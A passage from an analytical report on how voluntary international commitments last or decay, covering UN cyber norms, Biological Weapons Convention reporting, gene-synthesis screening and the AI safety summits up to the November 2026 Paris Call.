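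Russia, for example, gave the working group a review of how well its laws complied with the norms while other states were accusing it of breaking them in Ukraine. Such a review can be accurate without showing what a country's intelligence agencies do abroad.

Even voluntary self-assessment was controversial. Russia and Iran opposed tools for carrying out the existing norms, and the working group's final report did not explicitly mention the survey. The report took note of the chair's draft checklist of practical actions, and governments agreed to keep working on it in the new forum. Cuba and Iran had opposed the checklist, and the United States, Egypt and Russia had expressed reservations. The Paris Agreement, by comparison, requires most members to report regularly.

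### The 2018 Paris Call

France tried to build support for cyber norms outside the UN. In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which sets out nine principles. (The Paris Call on AI of November 2026 is a separate text.) One principle opposes the theft of trade secrets in much the same words as the Obama–Xi pledge, and others cover elections, critical infrastructure and the spread of malicious tools. The call attracted more than 1,200 supporters, including about 80 states and 700 companies. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia have not.

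Signing was easy because supporters did not have to set targets or report on their progress, and there was no procedure for removing those that ignored the principles. The most substantial follow-up came from six working groups that France set up in 2020, which published their results in November 2021. The call appears to have produced little on that scale since. Some of its work has continued elsewhere, notably in the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024 to address the trade in commercial hacking tools. Kastelic found that some states drew on initiatives of this kind when proposing additions to the UN's guidance.

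The Paris Call has therefore probably become dormant while keeping almost all of its signatories. Participation churn would not have predicted this, because supporters had no reason to leave. The number of signatures was also a poor measure of commitment, since a company could sign without changing how it built or sold its products.

### Measurement and institutions

There was much better evidence on compliance with the Obama–Xi pledge than with the UN norms, but no body was responsible for acting on it. FireEye's figures informed journalists and American officials, and the officials had to decide for themselves whether to complain, negotiate or retaliate. Until the end of 2016, they could raise the matter in the dialogue. By the time officials publicly declared a breach, the dialogue and its successor had both lapsed. The remaining options were criminal charges, which China could ignore,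 and tariffs, which were about much more than hacking.

The UN norms have survived longer, with help from regular meetings and a professional secretariat, but their survival doesn't depend on compliance. Governments can attend every session, reaffirm all eleven norms, and still conduct operations that other members regard as breaches, so Russia has had no need to leave. Gray's count of meetings and outputs would correctly show an active forum, but it wouldn't measure whether governments refrain from attacking power stations.

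These two cases can't establish that verification makes states comply or that institutions make commitments last, because the commitments differ in many other ways. The pledge involved two countries, a fairly narrow subject, and a powerful victim that was threatening sanctions, whereas the norms cover every UN member and a wide range of conduct. American pressure may explain why Chinese hacking fell, and measurement may have mattered mainly because it made that pressure easier to justify and direct. Counting breaches of the UN norms in a similar way might achieve little unless some state was willing to act on the results.

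Several governments have proposed adding verification to the norms. China, Cuba and Pakistan suggested an impartial international body to identify attackers, arguing that accusations by individual states are political. Other governments, including the United States, Germany and France, emphasized that each state decides for itself who is responsible for an attack. The working group's final report did not record the debate. An international body would need access to intelligence that governments rarely share, and if it followed the Global Mechanism's consensus rule, an accused state could veto the finding against it.

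## Biosecurity: yearly reports by states and screening by gene-synthesis firms

Governments came closer to creating an international body to check on biological weapons than they have for cyberattacks. They negotiated for more than six years over a protocol that included visits and investigations, but the talks collapsed in 2001. They still have only a yearly exchange of reports, which began in 1987 and which many states ignore. In 2009, five companies that make DNA to order adopted a voluntary protocol for screening orders. Both arrangements have lasted and gained participants, although no outside body routinely checks whether the reports are accurate or the screening works.

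### What states report

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It is binding and had 189 members as of September 2025, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

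At a conference in 1986, members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's biological work. Reports on each calendar year are due by 15 April of the next. The forms cover high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes, and vaccine factories. A state with nothing new to declare can say so on the cover sheet. Members last made major changes to the forms in 1991.

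The ban is binding, but reporting is voluntary in practice. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, explain that members originally called the reports "politically binding" and still disagree about whether this requires them to file or only encourages it.

### Four decades of returns

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), by the small UN office that collects the reports, gives the number of states that filed in each year up to 2021. The columns show the last digit of the year:

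| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | | | | | | | | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| 1990s | 29 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 51 | 52 | 46 | 41 | 38 |
| 2000s | 40 | 41 | 41 | 35 | 43 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 63 | 67 |
| 2010s | 71 | 69 | 69 | 65 | 72 | 73 | 83 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| 2020s | 85 | 92 | | | | | | | | |

2021 was the first year in which half the members filed returns. Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns in 2023. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of reports on the convention by the researcher Richard Guthrie, gives 106. Returns reached a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of members. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had filed that year's return, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

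Individual states have filed less consistently than these totals suggest. Only nine filed every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia (including the Soviet returns), Spain, Britain and the United States. In a session transcribed by the United Nations (2025), the head of the support unit said that 63 states had filed in each of the past six years and 35 had never filed. That leaves about 90 that have filed at some point but missed at least one of those six years. A state that skips a year remains a full member of the convention, so missed reports have damaged the convention much less than the banks' exits damaged their alliance.

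Most of the reports are not public. States published 35–40% of their reports between 2017 and 2021, 31 of the 104 in 2023, and about 35% of those filed by August 2025. Governments can read one another's unpublished reports, but they seem to do so rarely. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 national officials who handle the convention. 29% said they never looked at other states' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and 7% did so regularly. Intelligence analysts may read them more closely, but if so they don't share their conclusions with other member states.

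The support unit cannot analyse the reports because members have not authorized it to do so. Shearer and colleagues write that the reports have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. In the 2024 poll, 77% of officials thought it would be useful to discuss the reports collectively, as governments do with climate reports under the Paris Agreement.

### What a staff of four can do

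Members created the support unit in 2006, and it has four staff, up from three before members agreed in 2022 to expand it. Members must renew its mandate at each review conference, about every five years. By comparison, the organization that implements the chemical weapons treaty carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Before the unit existed, UN officials compiled the returns into a document, typically over 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and sent printed copies to governments. They had no explicit authority to remind states that had not filed. The new unit's staff began sending reminders and answering questions in 2007, and returns rose from 58 to 66 that year. But the number had been rising since 2003, when it was 35, and it grew by only seven over the next eight years. The table therefore gives little support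 to the idea that creating a secretariat was enough to raise participation.

The unit's recent training provides better evidence. Between 2022 and August 2025, its staff held 55 events on how to prepare a yearly report, attended by 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of states that had never filed one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Officials told the unit that they lacked technical knowledge, staff, or the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their own government. These reasons fit the managerial theory, which emphasizes lack of capacity.

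However, part of the increase may have come from asking less of states. In 2012 and 2013 members agreed to consider a "step-by-step" approach, which would let a state submit forms one at a time and face no consequences for a "less than perfect" return. A count of returns does not distinguish a cover sheet with nothing to declare from a detailed account of a country's laboratories.

### Why partial reporting persisted

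Filing a yearly report takes little work. A third of the officials polled in 2024 said that preparing one took them more than two weeks, which is a modest burden for a government with a biodefence programme but a larger one for a health ministry with few staff. A state that doesn't file faces no penalty, and few governments will notice because few read the reports. States that file regularly and states that don't therefore have little reason to change what they do.

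The treaty has no expiry date and returns are due every April, so the exchange continues unless members decide to end it. A country's officials can keep filling in the form while its diplomats disagree about everything else, and the exchange continued after the verification talks failed. States filed 41 returns in each of 2001 and 2002 and 35 in 2003, and then the number began to rise again.

As with the UN's cyber norms, the need for consensus has probably helped the exchange of reports survive but also kept it weak. Members have failed for decades to agree to make the reports compulsory or substantially update the forms. Russia, for example, wants states to report their military biomedical work in other countries.

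### Soviet returns during a secret weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was one of three governments that formally kept its text. After signing, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under the convention but had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council.

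According to the support unit's table, the Soviet Union submitted a return every year from 1987 to 1991, while it was committing the most serious known breach of the treaty. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed, and Russia acknowledged it in that year's return. Members had added a form for past weapons programmes in 1991, but Russia used it to report the programme only after its leaders had decided to tell the truth.

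This is strong evidence that a legally binding ban without verification does not guarantee compliance, at least from a powerful state that thinks it can avoid discovery. The ban may still have been useful. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. But many governments may never have wanted such weapons, which are hard to control and could infect their own troops.

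Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union either. American satellites could photograph the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. When the Soviet government let American and British experts tour four sites in January 1991, the experts concluded that the work there was offensive. But they already had information from a senior Soviet scientist who had defected in 1989, so it's unclear how much they would have learned from routine inspections without a tip.

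### The 2001 collapse and the new working group

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to strengthen the treaty, and the group went on to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The chair's final draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Members also disagreed about export controls, which some developing countries considered discriminatory and wanted to limit. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

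No replacement followed for two decades. CBW Events (2025) notes that the group could have carried on if its work had not required consensus, as several delegates wanted at the time. The working group that members created in 2022 to strengthen the convention also requires consensus. It covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and meets for up to 15 days a year.

The working group has repeatedly come close to agreement. In December 2024 one state blocked a plan for a special conference to set up two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. A year later the group failed to adopt its final report. The following Monday, procedural objections from Russia led members to close their annual meeting on the day it opened. According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*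 (2025), Russia had raised the same objections in the previous two years, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave it explicit support.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to the support unit's calculation in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage overstates how close the report is to success, because the unresolved text includes some of the hardest disputes, and no government has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised the broadest objections, while the United States has held out on several passages, including one on who may pay for the new work.

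The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference is due to consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create the two new bodies and set out what further talks on verification might cover, but it would not introduce the inspections that governments discussed in the 1990s. The United States has separately proposed using AI to help verify compliance, but left many details open when it presented the idea to delegates in December 2025.

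### The gene-synthesis consortium

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA with whatever sequence a customer specifies, mostly for ordinary research. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, recounts that the story drew attention to the possibility that someone might obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen by post.

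Five companies (Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) responded in November 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under their common protocol, members compare every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, check the customer's identity, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. Members may supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research.

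The consortium's founders had about 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, yet *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the American think tank IFP, also puts its share at roughly 80%. If both figures are right, companies outside the consortium grew about as fast as it did, even though it was recruiting. Alternatively, people may have kept repeating the founders' estimate. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the think tank AEI, says only that the consortium represents most of the world's capacity.

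An 80% share is also less reassuring for DNA screening than for a climate pledge. If companies responsible for 80% of emissions cut them by half, total emissions fall by 40%, but a customer whose dangerous order is refused by companies with 80% of the DNA market can try the rest. The benefit of each new member depends on how much harder it makes finding a company that doesn't screen. AI pledges may have the same problem where a single developer outside the agreement could release a dangerous system.

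The consortium has revised its protocol without obviously weakening it. The second version, from 2017, made mostly minor changes but added a promise not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. A third version followed in 2024.

Verification is weaker than the protocol's wording suggests. Before joining, a company must demonstrate that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require retesting afterwards. Outside tests have found serious gaps in providers' screening in practice. Growing membership is therefore poor evidence that the screening works.

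The companies may also have promised little that was new to them. In IGSC's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a GENEART executive said that all five founders already had strong internal biosecurity practices. If so, they resemble the nine companies in the earlier example that pledged to run a safety test they were already running. The protocol probably changed more at companies that had to build a screening system to join.

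### The cost of screening

Screening costs a consortium member money on every order, while a competitor outside the consortium can skip it. Software does the first comparison, but someone trained in biology has to review many of the orders it flags.

A made-up example shows why this could become harder to sustain as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose that a gene costs $90 to make and sells for $100, and screening costs $4 an order:

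| | Price | Cost of making the gene | Screening | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | $100 | $90 | $4 | $6 |
| Non-member | $100 | $90 | – | $10 |
| Member, after prices halve | $50 | $45 | $4 | $1 |
| Non-member, after prices halve | $50 | $45 | – | $5 |

Screening at first takes 40% of the member's profit. Once the price and the production cost have halved, it takes 80%, although screening costs the same as before. A non-member could then charge $48 per gene and make $3, while a member that matched that price would lose $1.

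Companies that skip screening can undercut those that do it, and this free-rider problem gives companies that screen a reason to want the same rules for everyone. Better software can lower the cost of screening, and many customers care more about speed and reliability than a difference of a few dollars. The consortium's growth suggests that undercutting has not yet made membership unaffordable, but its members may be mainly large companies that can spread the cost over many orders.

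### US guidance, funding conditions and law

The US government helped shape the industry's promise from the start. The consortium's founders said they had consulted the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for more than three years. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary screening guidance, which the consortium's recommendations closely match. When the IGSC (2018) announced its revised protocol, it said that companies using it would also meet the government's guidance.

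The Biden administration then tried to use research funding to create demand for screening. The health department broadened its guidance in 2023, and in 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screened. The requirement was due to take effect in spring 2025. Companies would not have been required to screen, but those that refused would have lost many of their American customers, which would have partly solved the undercutting problem.

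In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement provisions. The deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for a funding condition, this time with enforcement. In February 2026 AEI still described screening as something many large companies did voluntarily. So while stricter rules were pending, the industry was less regulated than it would have been under the old framework.

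Elsewhere, voluntary screening has made limited progress towards becoming law. In early 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had a general law requiring gene-synthesis companies to screen every order. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology bill, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and member governments. Some AI companies' safety pledges have become legal requirements faster.

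Other laws already give companies a reason to check what they sell. Many countries require a licence to export certain genetic material from dangerous pathogens, and the United States restricts who may possess some of it. A company that never checked its orders could break these laws without knowing. The voluntary protocol therefore partly helps members make checks they would need to make anyway.

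### What has kept the companies together

The consortium has had an easier political environment than the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. DNA companies also agree with their competitors to turn away some customers, but the FBI and the health department encourage them to do so, and few politicians would object to a company refusing an order for smallpox genes.

Members also have their own strong interest in avoiding a scandal. If DNA made by a company were used in an attack, the company could face lawsuits and lose the trust of universities and drug companies, and governments would probably impose rules on the whole industry. A large company might therefore find screening worthwhile even if some competitors did not screen, and Olson expected cooperation to survive free riding in this situation. This applies less to a small company that has little reputation to lose and competes mainly on price.

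Expected regulation may matter as much as regulation itself. A company that already follows the protocol will find it easier to comply with a law based on it, and consortium members have some influence over what officials consider reasonable. The American funding rule was delayed in 2025, and the consortium was still operating in February 2026. The delay was only a partial test of this explanation, because the administration had promised tougher rules and companies had no reason to think the government had lost interest.

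Membership may also have lasted because the consortium requires little of companies after they join. Regular retesting would give customers and governments much better evidence that screening works. It would also make membership more expensive and might expose some members' failures, so a few companies would probably leave unless governments or customers insisted on the tests.

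## The AI summits and the Paris Call of November 2026

Governments' promises on AI safety have even less structure behind them than the yearly reports on biological research. The AI summits that began in November 2023 have no membership, secretariat or reporting duty. Each host drafts a new declaration, and the governments that attend decide whether to sign it. Comparing the lists of signatories measures participation churn fairly directly. Compliance is much harder to measure because most of the governments' promises are too vague to check.

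### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop their own policies, support a network of scientific research, and meet again in 2024.

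The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three documents, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and an annex on safety science, and a larger group of ministers signed a statement the next day. The ministers made the most specific promise of the summit series. They would work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. An agreed threshold would have given outsiders something definite to check.

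No thresholds followed at the AI Action Summit in Paris, whose *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) dealt mainly with access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. A short passage on safety praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The statement hardly contained a demanding safety promise, so neither country was objecting to one.

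In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed a declaration built around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". One theme was safe and trusted AI, and its main product was a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practices. The United States, Britain and China all signed.

| Summit | Signatories | Notable absences | Main promise on safety | Treatment of earlier promises |
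|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the main AI powers | Identify shared risks and support research | First in the series |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 10 and the EU (leaders) | China | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Follows on from Bletchley, with no account of progress |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58–61 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain | Keep working on transparency and reliable information | Praise for earlier summits, with no account of progress |
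| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organizations | None of the main AI powers | Share testing tools voluntarily | No account of progress |
| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | – | – | – | – |

The range for Paris comes from two different counts. ThePrint reported 58 countries and Climate Action 61, probably because a few signed late.

The number of countries tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the safety promises became weaker. One explanation is that drafters had to satisfy more governments, including many with no frontier AI companies and little reason to care about thresholds. Another is that Britain invited a fairly small group to discuss extreme risks, whereas France and India were keen to attract investment and widen access to the technology. France and India might have written much the same texts even if only 28 countries had taken part.

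### Changes in who signs

Twenty-five of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley signed again at Seoul, according to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland were missing, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. Ireland's absence probably mattered little because the EU signed, but China's mattered much more because China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States.

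Each of the three governments below has refused at least one text. The last column covers the Paris Call, which President Macron launched in November 2026 outside the summit series.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

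Refusing one declaration has not stopped governments from signing the next, which makes the summits more durable than the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. A government cannot resign from a summit declaration as a bank could from the alliance, and the United States remains listed on the Bletchley Declaration whatever its current policy. An old signature is therefore very weak evidence of what a government now intends.

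A separate series of meetings on military AI, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), showed the opposite trend. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in 2023.

| REAIM meeting | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
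| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The military texts became more concrete as they lost support. The first was a general appeal for responsible use, while the third went into matters such as risk assessment, testing, training and clear chains of command. Some governments may have been happy to endorse the principle but not the practice, and if so the 35 that signed in 2026 were promising more than the 60 in 2023. Relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened by then, which could have lowered the number whatever the text contained. (The figure of 35 is from the meeting itself, and other states could still join.)

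The two series suggest that the number of signatories is a poor predictor of decay. The summits gained signatories as their safety promises weakened, while REAIM lost them as its promises became more specific. REAIM's losses still matter, because rules for military AI that neither the United States nor China accepts will not restrain the two countries most able to break them.

### What outlived the meetings

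Two products of the early summits have continued between meetings. One is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. After Bletchley, a minister announced it to the UK Parliament as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, a full report before Paris, and a second full report before New Delhi. Two shorter updates came out between the full reports. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries have nominated advisers.

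This is the closest thing the summits have to periodic reporting, but the experts report on the technology, not on the governments. Bengio's team has no mandate to write an equivalent of UNEP's gap report on climate promises, and would struggle to write one because governments have set no goal to measure against. The report could still help commitments last by making it harder for officials to deny that a risk exists.

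The report series has already continued after losing a powerful supporter. *TIME* reported that the United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second, and the experts published it anyway. Duplication may be a greater threat, as it contributed to the end of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members and a mandate for yearly reports.

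The other survivor is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain launched the first such institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate this work. The network, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the statement, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not founding members.

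The network has produced technical work as well as statements. For the first meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how far their results agreed. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This work is useful preparation for verification, because testers in different countries need to get comparable results before anyone can rely on them. But the exercises tested the institutes' own methods and did not give them the right to inspect companies' unreleased models.

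In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes what the members had mostly been doing anyway, even if it looks like dilution, and its neutral wording may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The network would probably count as alive or changing on Gray's test of meetings and outputs.

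Both surviving institutions depend heavily on Britain. Its AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, and Britain now coordinates the network. This fits the finding that staff help institutions last, but staff at a national agency are less secure than staff at an international organization. British budget cuts could weaken both the report and the network at once.

### Évian and the September call

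By mid-2026, leaders had become more worried about the most capable models. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June, they held a working session with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Kirton (2026) noted in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 leaders had met business executives in a formal summit session only once before, in 2011. He attributed the leaders' interest partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed weaknesses in their countries' cybersecurity.

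The leaders agreed to share data and work towards "impartial evaluations and common standards", according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). They also wanted an existing G7 group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. Kirton was optimistic that members would follow through, because they had averaged 74% compliance with their AI and quantum computing commitments from 2018 and 2025, and 91% with those from the 2025 summit. But the 2025 commitments were largely about using AI rather than making it safer.

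Three days before the summit, the US government issued a binding order for Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter argues that this made the other members want to depend less on American technology. The episode could lead them to seek common rules, which would give them some say in such decisions, or to build their own models, which would increase the number of competitors any future agreement has to cover.

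In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They also called on UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. France did not sign the appeal (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*) but produced its own text seven weeks later.

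### What the Paris Call contains

Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, after a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them on video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Its main promises are these:

| Subject | Who promises | Promise | What outsiders could check |
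|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All signatories | Establish a common framework for testing models and managing their risks | Whether a framework appears |
| Findings | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository | What appears, but not what signatories withhold |
| Disclosure | Developers | Reveal models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Only what companies reveal, unless they also allow testing |
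| Outside testing | Developers | Support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether testing happens, but hardly ever whether a refusal broke the promise |
| Shutdown | Developers | Build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | Very little without access to the company |
| Incidents | All signatories | Share information and develop early warnings | Very little, since most alerts would be private |
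| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer confidential channels free from retaliation | Whether the channels exist |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete of the new duties for companies. It covers models that a company uses internally, which public testing before a release would miss. It does not cover models that other people have already downloaded, which their developer can no longer switch off. The signatories acknowledged the related danger that users can strip the safeguards out of such "open-weight" models but promised no particular remedy.

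Two qualifiers greatly weaken the promise on outside testing. It applies "where appropriate", and testing should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that it is keeping the promise by carrying on as before. All the signatories also commit, in firmer language, to "strict compliance" with safety standards, overseen by national authorities and backed by independent evaluation. But these are only the ones that national authorities have established or recognized, so the commitment adds little in a country that has no such standards.

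The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two companies run the same test on similar models and find that both models give substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. One company cancels its release and the other goes ahead. If both publish their results in the standard format, both have kept this part of the promise. A common test is useful because it makes the companies' behaviour easier to compare, but it doesn't determine how they should act on the results.

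The signatories also did not name a date for their next meeting, a body to run the repository, or anyone to report to. On incidents, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This looks like a retreat from the September appeal, which had raised the possibility of an institution with powers of verification. But the leaders in September were mostly telling companies and the UN what to do, which is easy, while in Paris companies and governments were making promises about their own conduct and had more reason to be careful.

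The published versions differ slightly on verification. The French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text both list it among the areas where participants agreed on the need for quick results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word, possibly because the Canadian office copied an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, since none of the versions sets up a way to verify anything.

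### Who signed the Paris Call

Press reports named six governments, and the Dutch government named nine. Both lists were apparently correct when published. The Canadian page names the same six as the press and notes that the list was open to new endorsements and still changing.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
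| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Neither government explained why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was on one list but not the other. It could have withdrawn, but a clerical error is at least as likely. The safest count is therefore nine governments and either nine or ten companies.

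The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence does the most damage to the plan for common evaluation, because Google DeepMind is one of the companies that Bitter calls the "big three". Several signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, are not developing models like theirs.

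Support among governments was thin even compared with other texts from the same year. Of the 20 countries behind the September appeal, only five were on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All the G7 leaders had agreed at Évian to work towards common evaluation standards, but Germany, Italy and the United States were missing from a text that largely repeated the idea. Three governments joined within a day, so some may have needed more time to clear the wording. Others may have preferred to see what the United States did first.

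Governments were not generally reluctant to sign AI declarations in Paris that week. On 10 November, The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries were joining a separate French text on protecting children from AI. The United Arab Emirates signed that text and had signed the September appeal, but was on neither list for the Paris Call. Hardly any government wants to be seen opposing child protection, whereas rules for frontier models affect the most valuable US companies and relations with the US government.

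### Critics and defenders

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, objected that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. After the New Delhi summit, the group had argued more broadly in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It wants an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections, so that governments could agree on "red lines" and check that companies respect them.

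The record so far gives this argument some support, especially the disappearance of the Seoul promise on thresholds. But the prediction is too sweeping, because some voluntary arrangements have lasted for decades, including the exchange of biological reports and the G20. The comparison with nuclear inspection also has limits, which CeSIA partly concedes. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal equipment, but it is harder to establish what a model can do or what a company has been training in its own data centres.

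Macron presented the text as a shared diagnosis of "real risks to our collective security". He said the participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. The text's most persuasive defenders may be the safety groups that signed it, including LawZero, founded by Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. They presumably thought a weak text with OpenAI and Anthropic on it was more useful than a strong one without them. A company that has publicly promised to build shutdown mechanisms is also easier to criticize if an accident reveals that it has none.

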